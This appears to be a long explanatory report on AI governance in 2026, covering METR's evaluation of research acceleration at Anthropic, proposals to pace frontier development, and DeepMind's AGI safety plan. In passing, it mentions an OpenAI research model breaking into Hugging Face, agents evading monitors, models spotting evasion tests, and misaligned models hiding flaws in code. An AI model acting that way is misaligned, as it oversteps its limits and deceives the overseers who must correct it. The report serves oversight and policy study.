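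Apollo wants evaluators to test a company's specific safety claims, for example by trying to disprove a claim that its monitors would notice an agent trying to evade them. Such claims matter more now because, as Jotautaitė points out, AI monitors built from a developer's own models have become the main oversight of the agents it uses internally. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July and reported in October that it had gaps, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

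### Three measurements

Evaluators also need something to measure. On 17 September, days after Amodei's essay, the company proposed three quantities that every frontier developer could report, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*:

- **AI-led research:** how much of the work of developing AI is done by AI itself.
- **Oversight of agents:** how well the company can watch what AI agents do on its systems, and intervene.
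- **Compute allocation:** how the company divides its computing power between different kinds of work.

In a snapshot of its own figures, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic distinguishes AI that collaborates with people from AI that leads, which makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

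The 26% figure is a poor measure of speed. If a project takes 100 days and Claude does 26 days' worth of the work instantly, the other 74 days remain, so the project goes only 1.35 times as fast (100 / 74). Claude also helps with work that people lead, which could push the speed-up well above that, while delays elsewhere could hold it down. The share is more useful as a measure of how much people still decide. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, but this extends the company's own figures a long way.

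The oversight measure addresses the problem OpenAI had in July. Agents now delegate tasks to other agents, sometimes dozens at a time (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), so a person who approves the original task may never see most of the resulting actions. However, a company could report that its monitors cover nearly all agent activity and still miss an attack if the monitors cannot recognise one. Evaluators would have to test how well the monitors work as well as how much activity they cover.

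Compute allocation shows where a company is putting its effort, whatever its executives say about safety. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, but deciding which work counts as safety is harder. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable, and a company that wants to look careful can count all of that work as safety.

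Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor all three figures. During an assessment that autumn, METR was due to check how the company split its compute between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

That assessment concerned how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR worked on it from 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined figures on training, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but neither requested nor received access to try the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual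 requests, but METR still got more access than it expected.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise them.

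The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, such as changing its assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

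Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR dated these models, some of which will never be released publicly, by when most employees could use them.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have inflated the estimate based on its models alone.

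METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors, which could include hiring, had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. If the true overall figure is 1.4, AI's factor would be 1.32. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's contribution.

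The interviews help explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, and the gap between 12 and 2 shows that they are a poor guide to the company's overall pace.

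*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

These figures are relevant to Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which involves a doubling of the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reading is reasonable, but METR and Anthropic use different baselines. Anthropic compares progress with its *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If METR's baseline includes a slow period, progress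 could double by METR's measure without doubling by Anthropic's.

In the week METR published its report, Anthropic's stock market filing still said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after the report, Anthropic issued an amended prospectus declaring that the threshold had been met. There is no public evidence that the report caused the change, but investors and regulators could now compare the company's statement with an outsider's estimate.

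### What the redactions hide

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers must therefore rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

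The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure about it. Other experts might interpret it differently, and their disagreement would be informative, but they cannot see the data. The published analyses range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so narrowing that range to "about twice" must have depended heavily on the redacted evidence.

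Coverage of the result also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Readers could correct that impression if they had the full evidence, but without it most have little more than the headline figure.

Anthropic has legitimate reasons for secrecy. It argues that some information could help malicious users and that other information is commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in METR's report were meant to remove details that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But publishing details that help developers accelerate their research would work against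 a campaign to slow AI development.

The argument is stronger for methods than for results. A competitor can copy a training technique, but it learns much less from an estimate of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving. Judgements about what is too sensitive to share can also change quickly. On 15 October Anthropic named compute and training information as examples of what it could not fully share, and seven weeks later Kaplan disclosed an upper limit on the training compute of most of the year's Claude models.

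METR has published with far fewer gaps before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might be misaligned. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of research is closer to a company's competitive advantage, so it is harder to report on openly, but it is also what governments would most need to know before setting limits on pace.

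Someone other than the public could read METR's full report. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea, though he would accept the redactions if METR could not produce a report without them. A less confrontational arrangement would give a government agency the unredacted report when the public gets the redacted one, then release the redacted parts to the public after a fixed delay. A training method is less useful to a rival after six months, and outsiders could eventually check whether the evaluators had judged well.

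### Independence and authority

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence because it took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. But METR cannot do this work without access to companies, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether they let it in again.

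Personal ties are another weakness. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. One member of the November team discussed a job at Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves under the rules for financial auditors. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of these people know one another, so a strict rule might exclude nearly all of them. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds, as Anthropic plans to, should help.

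METR's record suggests that these ties have not made it timid. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence that had appeared since. Brinsa reports that in November METR also revealed that the private version of the August report expressed less certainty than the public one and described an overall speed-up of more than a factor of 2 as plausible. The public would probably not have learned this from Anthropic.

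METR could publish that criticism because it controls its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬, and METR may tell readers when a redaction affects a finding. That right is valuable because a company that can delete evidence secretly can make a weak case look strong. It loses some credibility if it has to leave a visible gap.

METR can report that a model is dangerous, but no published term lets it stop any of Anthropic's work. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions. It would be unwise to let a few evaluators halt a company's research based on an estimate that might be 1.3 or 3, but they could have a smaller power suited to weaker evidence. A written warning from them could require the company to suspend one training run or one internal use of a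 model for a few days, notify a regulator and have its board reply in writing. At OpenAI, such a warning in late May would have brought the agents' messages to the board more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

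## Proposals to limit the pace of AI that builds AI

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *How to pace the US frontier* by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country build AI above a specified level of capability.

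Dean Ball, a signatory quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". They were less worried about the current speed than about how much further AI might accelerate its own development.

### Why self-improvement is the trigger

Tests, protections and laws take time to put in place, and recursive self-improvement could shorten the time available for all of them. In the earlier tripwire example, doubling the pace of progress raised the necessary safety buffer from 25 points to 45.

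AGI would not necessarily speed up AI research. A model could match people at most office work while research continued at its usual pace, leaving overseers as much time as before. Another model might be useless at most jobs but so good at designing training runs that the next generation arrived in half the time. Safeguards would fall behind only in the second case, and a rule triggered by AGI would not cover it.

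In September, Amodei called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Kaplan has since written that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because they are still unsure how to align their models.

Self-improvement is still hard to measure. METR had employee-like access at Anthropic, but its estimate of the speed-up there still had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The main proposals therefore limit things that are easier to observe: how well a model predicts text, how a company divides its computing power, and when a new model may start helping with research.

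### Limits on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on how good their models may become at predicting text before oversight has to improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that most AI techniques only harness that intelligence. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, and perplexity gives the same information on a different scale.

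To calculate the loss, testers show the model text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign. Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%:

loss = −(ln 0.50 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.80) / 3 = 0.77

If a better model raised the 25% to 32% and left the others unchanged, its loss would be 0.69.

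Differences of this size appear to matter a lot. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI averages over tokens and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and a model with a loss of 0.69 would give it 50%.

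Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives one example of such a milestone: a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

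For example, developers might set a limit of 0.70 and agree to lift it once their monitors caught 95 of 100 evasion attempts that outside evaluators had planted. They could then train to a new limit of 0.65, which would have a harder test. If the monitors caught only 80, the original limit would stay until they caught 95, however long that took.

There might not be much time to agree on the details of these limits. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a developer 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement.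 Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test data.

Test losses are also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI took its test data from its own codebase, which its rivals do not have. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Each token is harder to predict when the same text is split into fewer, longer tokens, so a model can have a higher loss per token without being worse.

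Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve this fairly easily by building a shared dataset. Deciding which loss is dangerous is harder. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### Kaplan's reply

In the December post discussing Anthropic's training compute, Kaplan also published the loss curve for Claude models and explained why he would not rely on loss alone. His main evidence came from OpenAI's models, which he scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

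| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect gains from that stage, which produced much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

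Kaplan also thinks a company could cheat with little effort by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that had switched to a new training objective for what might be good scientific reasons.

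The third drawback is that a company that had reached the limit on loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains Claude, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

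Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the time under a limit to find better pretraining methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden jump if the limit were lifted or a company broke it. Thieves could pass the methods to a competitor that never accepted the limit.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would verify the figures. This would close the gap that let o3 through, but each added measure has problems. Models can recognise when they are being tested for evasion, and METR's wide range shows that any estimate of the speed-up would be uncertain.

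Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against treating a high loss as proof that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against stopping development at a low loss. He accepts that a model with a low loss tends to have at least a certain level of capability, so a developer that crosses the limit has almost certainly built something powerful. Larsen and colleagues also support a loss limit despite its faults, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think others could amend the standard once it existed, and that an overhang is harmful on balance only if the later jump in capability outweighs the time gained.

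### Moving compute out of capabilities research

A company could instead limit the resources it uses to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers move computing power from capabilities research to other work, mainly serving customers. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and the share used to serve customers rises from about 20% to 51%. The company's research would slow, but it could keep earning revenue from its chips.

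Unlike a limit on loss, this would slow reinforcement learning and the search for better methods as well as pretraining. Dean and Larsen count all work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, the preparation of training data, and AI agents that help with either.

A company would keep a database of every job run on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to classify the work. About every two weeks, it would publish the share of computing used for each type of work, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects classified as something other than capabilities research, so that outsiders could judge whether the labels were fair.

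An independent auditor would verify the results. Dean and Larsen want companies to include the disclosure in the safety plan they publish under California's SB 53, and later in documents that carry heavier liability, such as their financial reports. They claim that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead. If that means six percentage points, a reported 20% could be as high as 26%, which is still far below 66%. Nobody has built this system, so the 6% figure is untested, and a trial at one company would be more useful than further refinement on paper.

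The percentage would need regular adjustment because companies keep buying chips. If a developer's total supply of compute tripled in a year, 20% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, and the developer would be using nearly as much compute for capabilities research as before the cut. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to limit the amount of compute as well as the share.

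### Making a new model wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes his preferred speed limit, under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Staff could test the new model during that time, while research continued with the old one.

Waiting to use a new model for research would delay its successor by less than the length of the wait. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and the successor would take 120 days to build if the new model helped from the first day. During a 60-day wait, the older model would do work that the new one could have done in 30 days. The new model would then need 90 days to finish the rest, so the successor would be ready on day 150, a delay of 30 days.

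The table extends this example to three generations. Without a wait, the intervals between models are 120, 60 and 30 days.

| Wait after each model | Next model ready | Second ready | Third ready | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | Day 180 | Day 210 | None |
| 14 days | Day 127 | Day 194 | Day 231 | 21 days |
| 60 days | Day 150 | Day 240 | Day 300 | 90 days |
| 90 days | Day 165 | Day 270 | Day 330 | 120 days |

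A 60-day wait lengthens the first interval by a quarter but doubles the third, from 30 days to 60. The wait therefore slows development most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when overseers most need the time. The assumption that each model doubles the speed of research is generous. With a smaller speed-up, the wait would delay the next model less, but there would also be less acceleration to worry about.

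The more certain benefit is time to examine a model before it influences its successor, though this helps only if people use the time to do so. A misaligned model could hide flaws in the code or training data it helped to produce, and these might be much harder to detect afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring took 68 days to raise an alert about its agents' messages, so a 60-day wait would have ended before that alert.

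Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. It could lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long. Anthropic announced a six-week delay at the same time, which Parekh describes as postponing its next model's pretraining from November to January.

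The wait would end on schedule even if the tests had gone badly. Pachocki's limit would stay in place until oversight had improved, which makes it stricter in principle but easier to evade. Combining the two would be stronger than using either alone. Every much more capable model would face a minimum wait, which would be extended if evaluators could not show that their monitoring worked on it.

### What Congress might require

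The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in federal law:

1. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A speed limit, the 60- to 90-day wait, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government could pace the frontier by blocking training that it considered too risky.

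Amodei would let states pass stronger rules in most areas. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also insists that compliant companies should remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care.

These principles go further than the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under that draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026). Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before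 Congress.

The proposals give the power to stop work to different people, and require them to show different things.

| Proposal | Who could stop the work | What they could stop | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's loss limits | Each developer, through its own promise | Training below an agreed loss | That the model would cross the limit before oversight reached its milestone |
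| Dean and Larsen's reallocation | Each developer, with an auditor checking its figures | Capabilities research above an agreed share of compute | That the research exceeded its share |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Use of a new model to improve later ones | That the model advances the frontier |
| Amodei's speed limit | The government, by law | The same use, for perhaps 60 to 90 days | That the model is much stronger |
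| Amodei's power to block | The government | A training run | That the training is too risky |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government, through a court | A model | An imminent catastrophic risk |

"Imminent" is the most restrictive word in the table. Self-improvement is dangerous partly because each step can look tolerable until the next one has begun. An official who had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent would probably have to wait until a model had caused serious trouble, and the strongest evidence would be inside the company. If new models were arriving every 30 days, the court might also be ruling on one the developer had replaced.

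A court protects companies from arbitrary decisions, which matters in a country whose government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market in June. A bill could keep that protection while allowing earlier action. It could let an agency suspend a training run for two or three weeks on reasonable suspicion, but require it to persuade a judge before extending the suspension. Licensing evaluators would also help, because a company could not choose one with no relevant expertise.

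### The case against pacing

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so the largest developers were asking for regulation of their own industry. Amodei's November proposals got little support outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026).

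The charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and the leaked draft's compute threshold could eventually have covered start-ups. But a common loss limit would stop the leaders first and let everyone else catch up, and a waiting period that covered only models that advance the frontier would not affect a start-up until it overtook the companies that proposed it. A legislator worried about capture could support the loss limit and the waiting period while exempting small companies from some of the paperwork.

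Competition with China is a more serious objection. If Chinese developers were six months behind and did not slow down, three generations of 60-day waits, as in the timeline above, would use up about half of the American lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to restrain China, including one on chip security.

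Whether he is right depends on the size of the American lead and on how well American companies guard their methods. Slower American progress could also slow Chinese developers, to the extent that they learn from American models. But if someone stole a stock of unused methods, it would speed them up. Security therefore has to improve along with any slowdown, or the main result could be a smaller American lead.

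Supporters of a full pause think pacing is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who he thinks should stop. He had read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he thought 85 was closer. If superhuman AI is six generations of Claude away, as he assumes, the waits would total only 84 days.

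Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes that careful developers can make it safe. This last belief is the main point of disagreement. A 90-day wait is valuable if researchers are a few months of work away from reliable oversight, but if they do not know how to achieve it, no fixed number of days is enough and only a limit tied to progress in oversight makes sense. Pachocki's proposal is closer to a pause than Amodei's, since work past the limit would stop until the milestone was reached.

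In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They favour reforming institutions and strengthening society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

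This argument works well for jobs, medicine and government, where a better model changes little until people reorganise their work around it, but it is less reassuring about agents inside an AI company. OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face without any institution having to adopt it first. AI research may well be where AI outpaces people, if it does so anywhere, because the work consists largely of programming and experiments whose results a computer can check.

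Resilience has an advantage over all the pacing mechanisms because it does not depend on a trigger. A hospital that can restore its systems after a cyberattack is safer whether the attack comes from a frontier model, an older downloaded model or a person working alone. But hospitals, banks and utilities need years to prepare, and slower frontier development would give them more time.

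## Google DeepMind's technical safety plan for AGI

In April 2025, thirty current and former Google DeepMind researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which describes how the company meant to prepare for AGI. The plan covers an AI system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, the fourth of five levels on the company's own scale. No such system existed, so the researchers had to choose safeguards that they could not yet test on one.

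Shah and colleagues think developers of most technologies should release a product in stages, watch for problems and fix what they find. This doesn't work for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because even one would be unacceptable. But precautions against a distant danger may turn out to be useless or counterproductive. The plan therefore covers dangers that could follow from foreseeable improvements in AI. It postpones work on others, including superintelligence and models that edit their own weights, until there is more evidence.

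The plan focuses on two kinds of risk. Misuse is when a person uses a model to do harm, and misalignment is when the model knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The plan leaves out harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault, because preventing these often takes new norms and institutions.

### Five assumptions, twenty months later

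Shah and colleagues expect developers to keep building frontier models roughly as they do now, by combining large amounts of computation and data with better algorithms for learning and search. If progress stalled, their safeguards would be much less necessary because the danger would be smaller. If a different method took over, such as software copies of human brains, the techniques for overseeing and training models might no longer apply, and Google DeepMind would have to rethink the plan.

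The methods have not changed much, but the sources of progress have shifted. The 2025 paper relied on an estimate that algorithms become about 2.8 times as efficient each year; Ho and colleagues later estimated about six times. Such gains are compatible with the assumption, but the safeguards against misuse also require dangerous capabilities to appear in the models of a few large developers who can control access to them, and faster gains make that less likely.

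The plan also assumes that AI will keep improving after it matches the best people. If this is wrong, the company will have built more oversight than it needed, but no safeguard will fail. Wrongly assuming that AI would stop at that level would be serious, because people cannot reliably judge work they don't understand. In 2025, the clearest evidence that AI can surpass the best people came from narrow tasks such as chess, in which the best program's rating implied that it would win 98.8% of the time against the strongest human player in history. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The same year, no model that Epoch AI tested met the organization's standard for staff work on any task, so AI can surpass the best people at one kind of work while falling short of ordinary professionals at another.

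Shah and colleagues assume only that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive and that 2030 is plausible. They therefore favour "anytime" safeguards, which a developer could add to its existing systems at short notice. If AGI is decades away, these safeguards will still work, but the developer may have neglected slower research that could offer stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs of safety. The 2026 forecasts range from two or three years (Hassabis) to a median of 2050 (the expert panel), which is a good reason to keep the paper's assumption about timing.

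The plan allows for AI research that speeds itself up. Shah and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simple model from economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, *I* the research effort and *θ* a constant:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *β* how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress then accelerates if the ratio *λ*/*β* is above 1. An analysis that DeepMind cites estimated the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess. The median estimates for four other areas of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which biases it towards faster progress, and growth in the supply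 of chips, which biases it towards slower progress.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before supports the assumption that AI can accelerate research, but it does not show that the ratio is above 1, because a slowdown could follow a single doubling. DeepMind's preparations for handing safety research to AI will have been less urgent than they seemed if the acceleration fades, while human review will be the first safeguard to fail if the acceleration is stronger than expected.

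The most important assumption is approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities do not leap far ahead of the computation, data and research effort behind them. Progress may still be very fast in calendar time if those inputs grow fast. This assumption lets DeepMind test its methods on today's models, set warning thresholds and postpone work on remote dangers. If it is false, a model could go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. The evidence in 2025 was fairly reassuring. One study predicted overall benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computation, and models very rarely went from chance-level to more than 90% accuracy in one step.

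The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within six months, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Companies publish too little about their computing power and research effort for outsiders to tell whether these inputs also rose suddenly, so only the developers can properly check the assumption the plan most depends on.

One danger the plan postponed already deserves another look, which is that a model that learned a great deal while working might revise its ideas so thoroughly that its goals changed, undoing its safety training. Shah and colleagues set this aside partly because models were poor at learning new skills on the job. They cited the original ARC-AGI benchmark as a test of that ability and advised developers to keep watching it. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup. That score undermines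 one reason for waiting, though it doesn't show that any model's goals have drifted.

### Keeping dangerous abilities from the wrong people

Defending against misuse begins with finding out what a model can do. Under DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, specialists set capability thresholds and test whether the model has reached them, as in an if-then commitment. Testers should try as hard as a motivated attacker to bring out the model's full ability. In one case, researchers raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by as much as 20 times with changes such as giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. Shah and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much effort is enough.

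If a model is dangerous, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests and restricts who can use its riskiest abilities. Removing those abilities would be better, but researchers dispute whether any existing method does so. Shah and colleagues base their access checks on those used by banks, which verify customers' identities and look more closely at high-risk customers. A developer could ask biologists how they intend to use the model and then watch for activity that doesn't fit. It could also let everyone use the model and check permissions only when someone requests sensitive help, which would spare most users the inconvenience.

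An attacker who steals the weights can remove all of these protections. The plan calls for giving employees access to the weights only when they need it, and only through narrow software interfaces that security staff can defend. Special hardware can also keep a model encrypted while it is running. Encryption is easier to arrange for a finished model than during training, when engineers need to find and fix errors.

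The developer also monitors how people use the model. A small classifier called a probe can check the model's internal activity with very little compute, and a separate language model can examine the conversation more carefully. Human reviewers are slower but may be harder to fool. A sensible system runs the least demanding checks on everything and passes doubtful cases to the more demanding ones. It can then end the conversation, instruct the model to refuse, or switch the user to a weaker model.

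Finally, a red team tries to defeat the safeguards. Because real attackers may spend much more time trying than the red team does, Shah and colleagues would give the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or deliberately loosened settings. This kind of testing has improved quickly. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met its goal for automated jailbreak-finding almost three months early, although in February 2026 it had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it.

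### Training a model well and preparing for failure

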